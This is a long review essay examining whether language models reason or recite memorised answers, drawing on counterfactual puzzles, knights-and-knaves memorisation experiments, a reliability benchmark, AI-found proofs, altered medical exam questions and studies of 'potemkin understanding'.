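These results don't show that GPT-4 could only recite. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88%. Tasks and models that scored well under the normal rules also tended to score well under the changed ones, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reason to some degree and recite to some degree. They also accept that some of the changed tasks may be harder. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key might first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead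 of one.

### Controls from animal and infant research

The question about the next number is a control, a comparison that rules out another explanation for a result. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI research needs many more controls. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain how they reached an answer, so psychologists change the test to find out. The same approach suits language models because their explanations may be memorised.

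Mitchell's cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of experts seemed to confirm his ability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions to which they didn't know the answer. Hans failed, because he had been reading small changes in the questioner's posture. The paper also describes a modern equivalent, an image classifier that was very good at recognising horses because many of the horse photos had a copyright tag.

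Pfungst kept the arithmetic the same and removed the cue. Changing the numbers in a problem similarly stops a model from relying on a memorised answer, and changing a rule tests whether it is relying on a memorised method. A control can also reduce the risk of judging a model unfairly. Without the question about the next number, a critic could say that GPT-4 understood addition and had only misread the instructions.

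Mitchell set out six principles for testing AI in a 2026 article in *AI Magazine*. According to *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), which summarises six such principles, researchers should guard against seeing human qualities in machines, check that a test measures what it is supposed to, and value negative results. They should also distinguish performance (what a subject does on a test) from competence (what it is able to do). A hungry or distracted baby may fail a test it could have passed, and a model can fail because of an odd prompt.

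*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar complaint about studies of whether AI systems scheme against their users. It compares these studies with the earlier search for language in apes, and criticises many of them for having no hypothesis and no control condition.

Mitchell's argument applies most strongly to studies that report only a high score. It applies less to the work described here, because changing a puzzle's details is already a kind of control. Even in this work, though, the distinction between performance and competence affects how we should interpret a failure.

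### Memorising and reasoning at the same time

A model can both memorise and reason, so evidence of one isn't necessarily evidence against the other. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) by making models memorise puzzles and then checking what else they had learned.

They used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, Bob would have to be a knight, but then his claim would be false. So Ann is the knight and Bob is the knave. Now suppose Bob instead says, "At least one of us is a knight." If Ann were a knight, Bob would have to be a knave, but then his claim would be true. So changing Bob's statement makes Ann the knave and Bob the knight, the reverse of the first answer.

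Xie and colleagues took two existing models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, and trained them further on up to 1,000 puzzles of a given size. They then changed one statement, or part of one, in the puzzles that a model had learned to solve, and counted how many it still got right. Their memorisation score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) ÷ all puzzles

A model that solves all 100 of its training puzzles, but only 50 of the changed versions, scores 0.5. Scores on the largest puzzles, which had eight people, were around 0.5. The models did worse when the logic changed than when only the names or wording did. They did worst when the roles were swapped so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, solving almost none of these puzzles.

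The models' accuracy on puzzles they had never seen also rose throughout the training, which suggests that they had learned more than the answers. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too. After GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with final answers but no reasoning steps, it went from solving almost no new eight-person puzzles to 52% of them. Memorised answers can't explain this improvement, because the new puzzles had different answers.

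The memorisation score also rose during training, partly because of how it is calculated. Suppose that a model first solves 20 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 2 of them after a change, for a score of 0.18. Later it solves all 100 and still solves 50 after a change, for a score of 0.5. The share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a change has also risen, from 10% to 50%. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in their models. More of the training puzzles counted as memorised, but a model that had solved a puzzle also became more likely to solve the changed version.

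In one experiment, every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role, but Llama 3 8B still got better at solving new puzzles. It may have learned from the roles that were right. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the training answers were wrong, but it could improve when no more than half were wrong.

A failure on a changed puzzle is therefore good evidence that the model had memorised the original, but weak evidence that it can't reason about other puzzles. The puzzles about lying knights are different, because a model can fail all of them by assuming that knights tell the truth, as they do in the usual version.

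### Solving a question once and solving it every time

By late 2026 the best models could easily do all of these tasks on most attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead looked for simple questions that such models still get wrong. Their Google DeepMind test, *Humanity's First Exam*, was published that November. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout but not the underlying task. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

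Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would be right at least once in 16 attempts at a family of prompts (four attempts per prompt), and how often it would be right all 16 times.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Family solved at least once | Family solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
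| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues argue that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. If so, the gap between the last two columns measures reliability. This is mostly right, but a family counts as solved after one correct answer in 16, to any of four questions, which is a low bar. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time with one attempt at a prompt and 97.9% with four, so most of its failures were on prompts it got wrong every time. Averaged across the 18 models, such consistent failures made up about half of the shortfall, and the rest came from prompts that a model sometimes got right.

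Even a consistent failure needn't be a failure of understanding. A model that doesn't understand counting should fail all four counting questions in a family. But for the top 12 models, only one prompt caused trouble in between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three, so something about that prompt was hard even though the task was the same.

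Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions, or miscounts. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a common cause. More reasoning didn't help much with visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of families it solved every time rose from 55% to 98% in maths and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% in vision tasks.

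The errors most relevant to understanding were much rarer. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed, as it would if it were repeating a memorised answer. This happened in less than 1% of all attempts, although the figure is approximate because another language model classified the errors.

We can't treat these rates as typical of everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out later than that group. People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried each original question, and they were right 91% of the time on the ones that made it into the test. Someone with that accuracy, whose mistakes fell at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only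 21% of the time, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand counting.

So the gap mainly measures reliability, but it also depends a good deal on visual perception. We can't learn much from it about causal understanding, because only two of the 136 families are about cause and effect.

### Problems nobody had solved

The same kind of model that misses a changed detail in a riddle can do original mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes "intellectual whiplash" after Apple researchers called AI reasoning an illusion and an OpenAI model then solved a famous open problem in one shot in May 2026.

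Later that year an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies that a wave can stay very sharply focused for only a short time, so it is usually much less focused than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the model proved it in every dimension, and that the key was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

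The model can't have memorised this proof, because nobody had written it. It could have memorised many of the techniques, including those in the 2019 paper, and human mathematicians also build on techniques they have learned. But it had to combine them in a new way, and every step had to be valid. A step that used an old result where it no longer applied, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the round-table problem, would have failed the check in Lean.

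The finished proof doesn't show how the model found it. A model that didn't know when techniques apply could still find a proof by trying enough of them and discarding the failures. OpenAI's earlier release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model, provides some evidence against this kind of blind search. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only 78 of these results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by testing many candidates. Most were general arguments that have to cover every case. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far less than a search by thousands of agents would need. However, OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many failed approaches came before most of them.

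The model's lack of reported progress on roughly 3,600 problems isn't evidence that it lacks understanding, since mathematicians hadn't solved them either. A better test would be to take a proof the model has found, remove one of the theorem's assumptions, and ask the model which step no longer works. Researchers could then use Lean to check whether the model had found a real gap.

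## Medical exam questions with changed options or facts

No program can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof, so claims about AI models' medical knowledge rest largely on exams. The best-known test is MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a range of models tested in October on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.86% of them right. Vals AI, which ranks models, has archived its MedQA leaderboard because almost every recent model scores above 95%. But the questions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and Freyer and colleagues didn't measure how many.

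One way round this is to write new questions. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has a 200-question extension of a different medical test, which includes clinical images. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 79.5% on the published test and 64.7% on Mercor's version, while Gemini 3.7 Flash falls from 83.5% to 62.7%. The models may have memorised the published questions, but the new ones may also be harder. If difficulty were the only cause, we might expect all the models to lose about the same amount, but Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 21 points and GPT-5.4 lost 12. With only 200 questions, though, some of that difference could be chance.

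Altering an existing question gives a closer comparison because most of the question stays the same. The medical studies that do this tested models earlier than GPT-6.1 Sol, so they are more useful for interpreting a high exam score than for judging the best models of late 2026.

### Taking away the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A doctor who knew that the patient needed only reassurance would reject the other options and choose the new one.

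A clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was right for 68 of the 100 questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original question | Right option removed | Net loss, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 26 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o also did worse, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop, so we can't rank them.

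A model that reasons could still do worse on the altered version, because the task has changed. A person can often pick the best option in the original question without being sure that the others are wrong, but in the altered version they have to be sure. This weakens the argument by Bedi and colleagues that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the patient hasn't changed.

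If a question has three wrong options and a doctor independently rejects each one 95% of the time, the doctor will reject all three 86% of the time (0.95³). That is close to DeepSeek-R1's score on the altered questions, so a drop of that size could occur without any memorised answers. To score as low as Llama-3.3-70B, a doctor would have to accept each wrong option about a quarter of the time. That would be a real weakness, but it could come from poor judgement of each option as easily as from memorisation.

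The 32 questions that didn't pass the clinician's check probably have the same problem. Exam questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, and when the best option is removed, the second best may still be reasonable.

"None of the other answers" is correct in all 68 altered questions, so a model that had learned to distrust such options would also do badly, however much medicine it knew. A car wash test without the gift card question has the same flaw. Bedi and colleagues could have controlled for that distrust by using the phrase to replace a wrong option in some questions. They also didn't have doctors answer both versions, so we don't know how large a drop in score is normal.

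Some evidence suggests that "none of the above" questions are difficult in their own way. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on 30 medical tests, one of which includes such questions. Letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer raised their scores on nearly every test compared, but not on that one.

A drop in accuracy is better evidence of memorisation when the change should have made the question easier. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the wrong options in 175 questions with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make the right answer stand out. Yet when the models had to answer without the questions' images, all of them did worse than with the original options. This is better explained by the models having learned which options go with which question than by added difficulty.

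None of these changes alters the facts about the patient. They can show that a model relies on the wording of the options, but a model that still answers correctly after all of them might be unable to identify which facts about the patient determine the treatment.

### A fact that rules out the usual answer

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) changed the facts instead. They wrote 100 questions, called mARC-QA, based on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to get stuck on a familiar method when it no longer works. Each question is designed to prompt a habitual answer that the case doesn't support. Some contain a familiar cue along with a fact that makes the usual conclusion impossible. Others give a test result near the level at which doctors normally act, but for a patient to whom that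 level doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information before doing anything.

One question involves a patient taking an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting. In medical texts, a patient who takes one and becomes unwell often turns out to have bleeding in the brain. The patient in this question has no brain, so bleeding in the brain is impossible. GPT-4o still answered that it was possible because the patient's EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) was abnormal, but a patient without a brain can't have a normal EEG. The right answer was to find out more about the patient's history, since the patient might always have been lethargic. GPT-4o's mistake is over-activation, like the refusal to put water on the burning paper.

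The questions are hard for people too, as the five physicians who took the test averaged 66%, but the models did worse. The best were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%. The study by Bedi and colleagues lacks this comparison.

However, only five physicians took the test, and their score is surprisingly low given that Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most of a three-physician panel considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five chose the wrong answer. They averaged 36% on those 20 and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 got 51% on the same 20, so it must have got about 52% on the rest. The questions that were hard for the physicians were therefore no harder than the others for the model. This suggests that the physicians and the model may be making mistakes for different reasons, although 20 questions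 is too few to be sure.

Another possibility is that some of the 20 questions are flawed. Kim and colleagues argue against this because unclear or wrongly marked questions would make the answers inconsistent, but DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of the questions and consistently wrong on 40%. Their argument works for unclear questions but not for wrongly marked ones, because a solver who knew the real answer would consistently be marked wrong. They also inspected the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed, and found no systematic flaws.

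Some of the models' errors may depend more on the order of the answer options than on the patient. Warner and colleagues included mARC-QA in their suite and shuffled the options between runs. Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points when the order changed and by 2 points when it stayed the same. The differences for GPT-5.1 were 5 and 3 points. The average over all 61 models was 37%, but many of those models are small, so this average is a poor guide to the strongest ones.

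mARC-QA also has no ordinary versions of its questions, in which the tempting answer would be right. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, dealt with this by building 5,383 pairs of cases, changing only the evidence that distinguishes one disease from a similar one.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30% of the original cases correctly. When those cases were altered with new evidence, it kept the old diagnosis 51.87% of the time, gave the correct new one 29% of the time, and gave a different wrong one about 19% of the time. It got both cases right in 15.78% of all pairs. Among the pairs where each model had got the original right, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%.

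These results come closer to measuring causal understanding than a score on mARC-QA does, but they also have weaknesses. Chen and colleagues picked cases where the two diseases had been almost equally likely, so some of the correct original diagnoses may have been lucky guesses. They also used a language model to write the changes. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%, but they judged the quality of the cases rather than diagnosing them, so we don't know how often physicians would have kept the old diagnosis.

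GPT-5 was also one of three models that vetted the altered cases. In that role it was given the new diagnosis and judged whether the evidence supported it. Each case needed only two approvals, so GPT-5 may have rejected some, but it may well have approved diagnoses that it couldn't reach by itself.

### Asking which fact would have to change

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead gave the model a different answer and asked for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct. This is close to the last ability on Hills's list, naming the fact that would explain a different conclusion. It is also useful to someone who wants to know, for instance, whether a different statin would make grapefruit safe.

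Purkayastha and colleagues had six models each try to edit the cases in 150 MedQA questions so that the model's own answer would change. Each model answered the original question, and the first remaining option became the target. The model then proposed a change, rewrote the case and answered the new version. An attempt was valid if the model's new answer was the target and the change was both plausible and small.

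In one question, a man who weighs 50 kg probably has a blood clot in his lungs and needs a loading dose of heparin, an anticoagulant. A loading dose is a large first dose that brings the drug quickly to the level the doctor wants. The question gives the volume that the drug spreads through, 60 mL for each kilogram of body weight, and the desired concentration, 0.5 units per mL. So

dose = 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

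The target was 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed the man's weight to 100 kg. The dose is proportional to weight, so doubling the weight doubles the dose:

60 mL/kg × 100 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 3,000 units

A model that had memorised "1,500 units" as the answer to this question would have had no basis for choosing that change.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma accounted for 95 of these, from 150 attempts, and the other five models accounted for 133, from 750 attempts.

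| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

In 385 of the 672 failures (57.3%), the model changed the case but still didn't give the target answer. For example, one question describes a 24-year-old man with signs of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and asks which finding is most specific to his condition. GPT-4o mini proposed making the patient a woman, which didn't change the answer. In another 175 failures (26.0%), the model changed too much of the case. In 104 (15.5%), it asserted the target answer without changing a fact that would support it. The other 8 (1.2%) were in a format that the researchers' program couldn't read.

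The overall rate probably understates what the models can do, because some targets may be impossible to reach. In the heparin question, another option was 30 units. If that had been the target, a model that changed only the patient's weight would have had to make it 1 kg. In the Crohn's question, the target was a finding more typical of a different bowel disease, so a model might have had to rewrite several symptoms and test results, which would have counted as changing too much. Without scores from clinicians on the same task, we can't tell what a good result would be.

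GPT-4o mini judged whether the change was plausible in 837 of the attempts, and MedGemma did so in the other 63, although both models were also taking the test. No clinician checked their decisions. The result also depended on the tested model's own answer to the rewritten case, so a good change counted as a failure if the model then answered wrongly, and a useless change could count as a success if the model happened to choose the target.

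DeepSeek R1 Distill and GPT-4o mini had similar accuracy on the original questions, but GPT-4o mini produced more than twice as many valid changes. Exam accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could find the fact that an answer depended on.

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether models keep the same answer when a change shouldn't matter. They added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to each question and report that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. This figure is hard to interpret. The rates they list for the six models average 36%, not 20.3%. The added sentence often gave the patient's age as 45, and in one case it described a 45-year-old white man when the rest of the question described a 25-year-old woman. The models' answers were also somewhat random, so a few would have changed anyway.

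### Diagnosis before all the facts are in

Exam questions usually supply every fact the solver needs, but a doctor starts with only some of them. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published cases presented one stage at a time. At an early stage, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what the doctor knows so far. At a later stage, after receiving the test results, they had to give the final diagnosis.

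According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's summary of the study, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. Rao and colleagues report that failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. They conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them. These results would fit a model that relies on cached answers, because a complete case looks like a textbook description of one disease. To write a good differential diagnosis, a model has to know which diseases the missing facts could still confirm or rule out.

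The scoring exaggerates the contrast, though. A model got credit for a differential diagnosis only if it included every correct condition and no incorrect ones. If a model judges each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time, it will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time, and so fail about 80% of the questions. When Rao and colleagues analysed accuracy statistically, differential diagnosis came out about 21 points below final diagnosis, a real gap but much smaller than the gap in failure rates.

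The models were also tested with their optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores. The cases were public and may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised scores. No clinicians answered the same questions, so we don't know how often a doctor would fail to produce exactly the right list.

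## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

In a poem with an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this clearly and correctly when researchers asked about it. When they asked it to write text that followed the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. It seemed to recognise this when they showed it the result.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades. A model shows potemkin understanding when it correctly answers the questions that would convince us a person understood a concept, but gets other questions about the same concept wrong. The medical studies changed the options or the facts of a case, whereas this study keeps the concept the same and changes what the model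 has to do with it.

### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can't ask a student about every possible haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short test is still enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a question or two will expose it.

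The formal version starts with X, the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 (valid) or a 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which this is true:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

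Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: 5-7-5, 5-8-5, or any three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only someone with the right view would reject it. Now suppose a model follows the 5-7-5 rule but rejects every poem about trains. It passes the test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, but it also wrongly rejects a 5-7-5 haiku about a train.

F_l is the set of interpretations that models might hold. A keystone set is a valid test for models when F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on all of S but not on all of X.

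The argument explains why an exam can be a good test for people and a poor one for models, but it has two weak points. It counts every wrong answer as a misinterpretation, so a poet who miscounted a syllable once would count as misunderstanding haikus. It also assumes that researchers can find questions that no confused person would get right. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* states the premise more modestly, saying that one skill in people can "often" predict similar skills, while in AI it doesn't.

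### Thirty-two concepts

As a basic test of understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them.

Three tasks then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. In the classification task, a model judged whether something was an example of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a theme or a required word. In the editing task, it changed a text into an example or a non-example, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

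The published "potemkin rates" are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is double the actual error rate, which was about 27.5%. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the other 55% would have a rate of 0.55, but the figure is easy to misread as the share of examples the models misclassified.

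Halving all three figures would be a mistake too. Mancoridis and colleagues left the generation and editing rates as they were because guessing won't produce a sonnet half the time. Their detailed results support this, since Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of zero, makes sense only if all its answers were wrong.

Averaging the seven models' results and undoing the doubling gives these error rates:

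| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising game theory examples and worst at writing them, while the reverse was true for biases. Differences between the tasks might produce this pattern, which a simple lack of understanding wouldn't explain.

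The game theory prompts could be laborious. One kind asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse). Someone who understood Pareto optimality might still get this wrong without working it out on paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes a correct algorithm but can't carry it out, and notes that an external program can run the algorithm instead. When that works, the model's trouble was with keeping track of the steps rather than with the idea. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so it largely determines the overall editing rate of 40%.

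A different problem with the bias questions is that experts can disagree about the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a particular bias. In one post, a young man worries about how closely his girlfriend guards her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he was assuming that other people have selfish motives. When the vote was two to one, a model marked wrong had given the same answer as one of the psychologists.

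### Whether people do the same

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the three tasks to people. They considered the objection that people might fail the tasks too, and replied with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. They chose those examples to illustrate the point, so we can't tell how many of the other mistakes were like them.

People can define things they can't apply. The student who offered "heat conduction" to explain the metal plate could probably have defined the term, and the physicians who averaged 66% on the mARC-QA questions had all passed medical exams. Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this, writing that we might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it a few times.

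They therefore simulated a stricter keystone set, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then tested whether the model could classify ten more correctly, and the extra requirement helped only modestly. But a model that classifies 95% of examples correctly will get all ten right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so this result doesn't distinguish a model with a strange idea of the concept from one that makes occasional slips.

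So a gap alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Its size might, but comparing sizes would require people to do the same tasks. The ABAB example is more unusual than the average error rate, because a person who knew that two words didn't rhyme would rarely offer them as a rhyme. But GPT-4o may have had trouble with planning rather than rhyme. A poet can choose the rhyming word first and build the line around it, while GPT-4o wrote its answer from left to right without a draft.

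### Asking a model to judge its own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradicted themselves or had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, like a person who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. They had nine models each write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, they showed each model every item it had written and asked whether the item was an example of the concept.

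The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time (the published score, 0.22, is double this rate). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini only 1.5%. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself 2% of the time but misclassified 23.5% of the examples that the researchers supplied, possibly because models give themselves easy examples. A low score on this test doesn't show that a model understands the concept, since a model that consistently applied the wrong rule, such as a 5-8-5 syllable pattern for haikus, would also pass.

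A second automated test starts with a question the model has answered correctly from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't need a list of concepts. The model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them and grades its own answers in separate queries. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error and should mark that version as wrong. The model's grades differed from the expected grades 31% of the time (0.62 when doubled).

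Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, because either the answer was wrong or the model rejected a right one. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered "third cousins", and then marked that answer wrong. The test misses any wrong answer that the model accepts, so the true rate may be higher.

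The bound covers mistakes of any kind, including ones that aren't misunderstandings. The model was told to reject any answer whose reasoning wasn't completely correct, so a small slip could count. Each conflict also proves only that the model went wrong in one of two steps, writing or grading. If it made mistakes equally often in both, an error rate of about 16% per step could produce conflicts in 31% of cases.

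Some of the highest error rates may come from models grading too leniently. A model that approved every answer would be wrong on about half of them, the ones with deliberate errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong 43% of the time, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL were each wrong 41% of the time. These three models rarely contradicted themselves about their own examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 31% of the time but had the lowest error rate on the MMLU test, at 18%, so the two tests seem to measure different weaknesses.

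### Models from 2026

None of the later studies reran the original 32 concepts on new models, so the evidence about whether the gap has shrunk is indirect. The clearest improvement is in following a definition given in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a term a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so they weren't just favouring unusual readings. Their selectivity, as the car wash studies use the term, was about 0.98 for Astra and 0.93 for Terra.

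Models have improved less clearly at judging their own examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On their scale, 1 means a model always agrees with itself and 0 means it agrees no more often than chance. The average score was 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples. These scores mean the models contradicted themselves 5.5% of the time on examples and 16.5% on non-examples, or 11% overall, the same as in 2025.

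That match is partly a coincidence, because the concepts and prompts were different. GPT-4o was among the most self-contradictory models in 2025 but came close to a perfect score on several of the new tests, so changing the test can matter as much as changing the model. Mancoridis and Hitzig also had models rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, barely better than chance, on questions it had rewritten itself. This supports the suspicion that "none of the above" options caused some of the errors on the altered medical exams.

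Self-consistency was a poor guide to safety. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and the more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their exam scores. The pattern held between models but not between concepts within one model, and it weakened a lot when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests. Still, it fits the 5-8-5 haiku example, where someone applies a wrong idea consistently.

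Other researchers have found related gaps in medicine and science. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, models had the relevant knowledge but didn't turn it into a decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes models that can recognise a faulty scientific question when asked to check it, but otherwise just answer it.

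*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original study, but it uses puzzles instead of familiar concepts. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Five models had to define the rule by writing a program for it. They also had to classify pairs of grids, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

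The five models solved 63% to 89% of the 400 ordinary puzzles, but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on no more than 8%. Writing the definition was among the hardest tasks, whereas in 2025 it had been the easiest. A model can recall a definition of "haiku" from its training data, but it has to work out the rule of a new puzzle, so a correct definition is much better evidence of understanding here.

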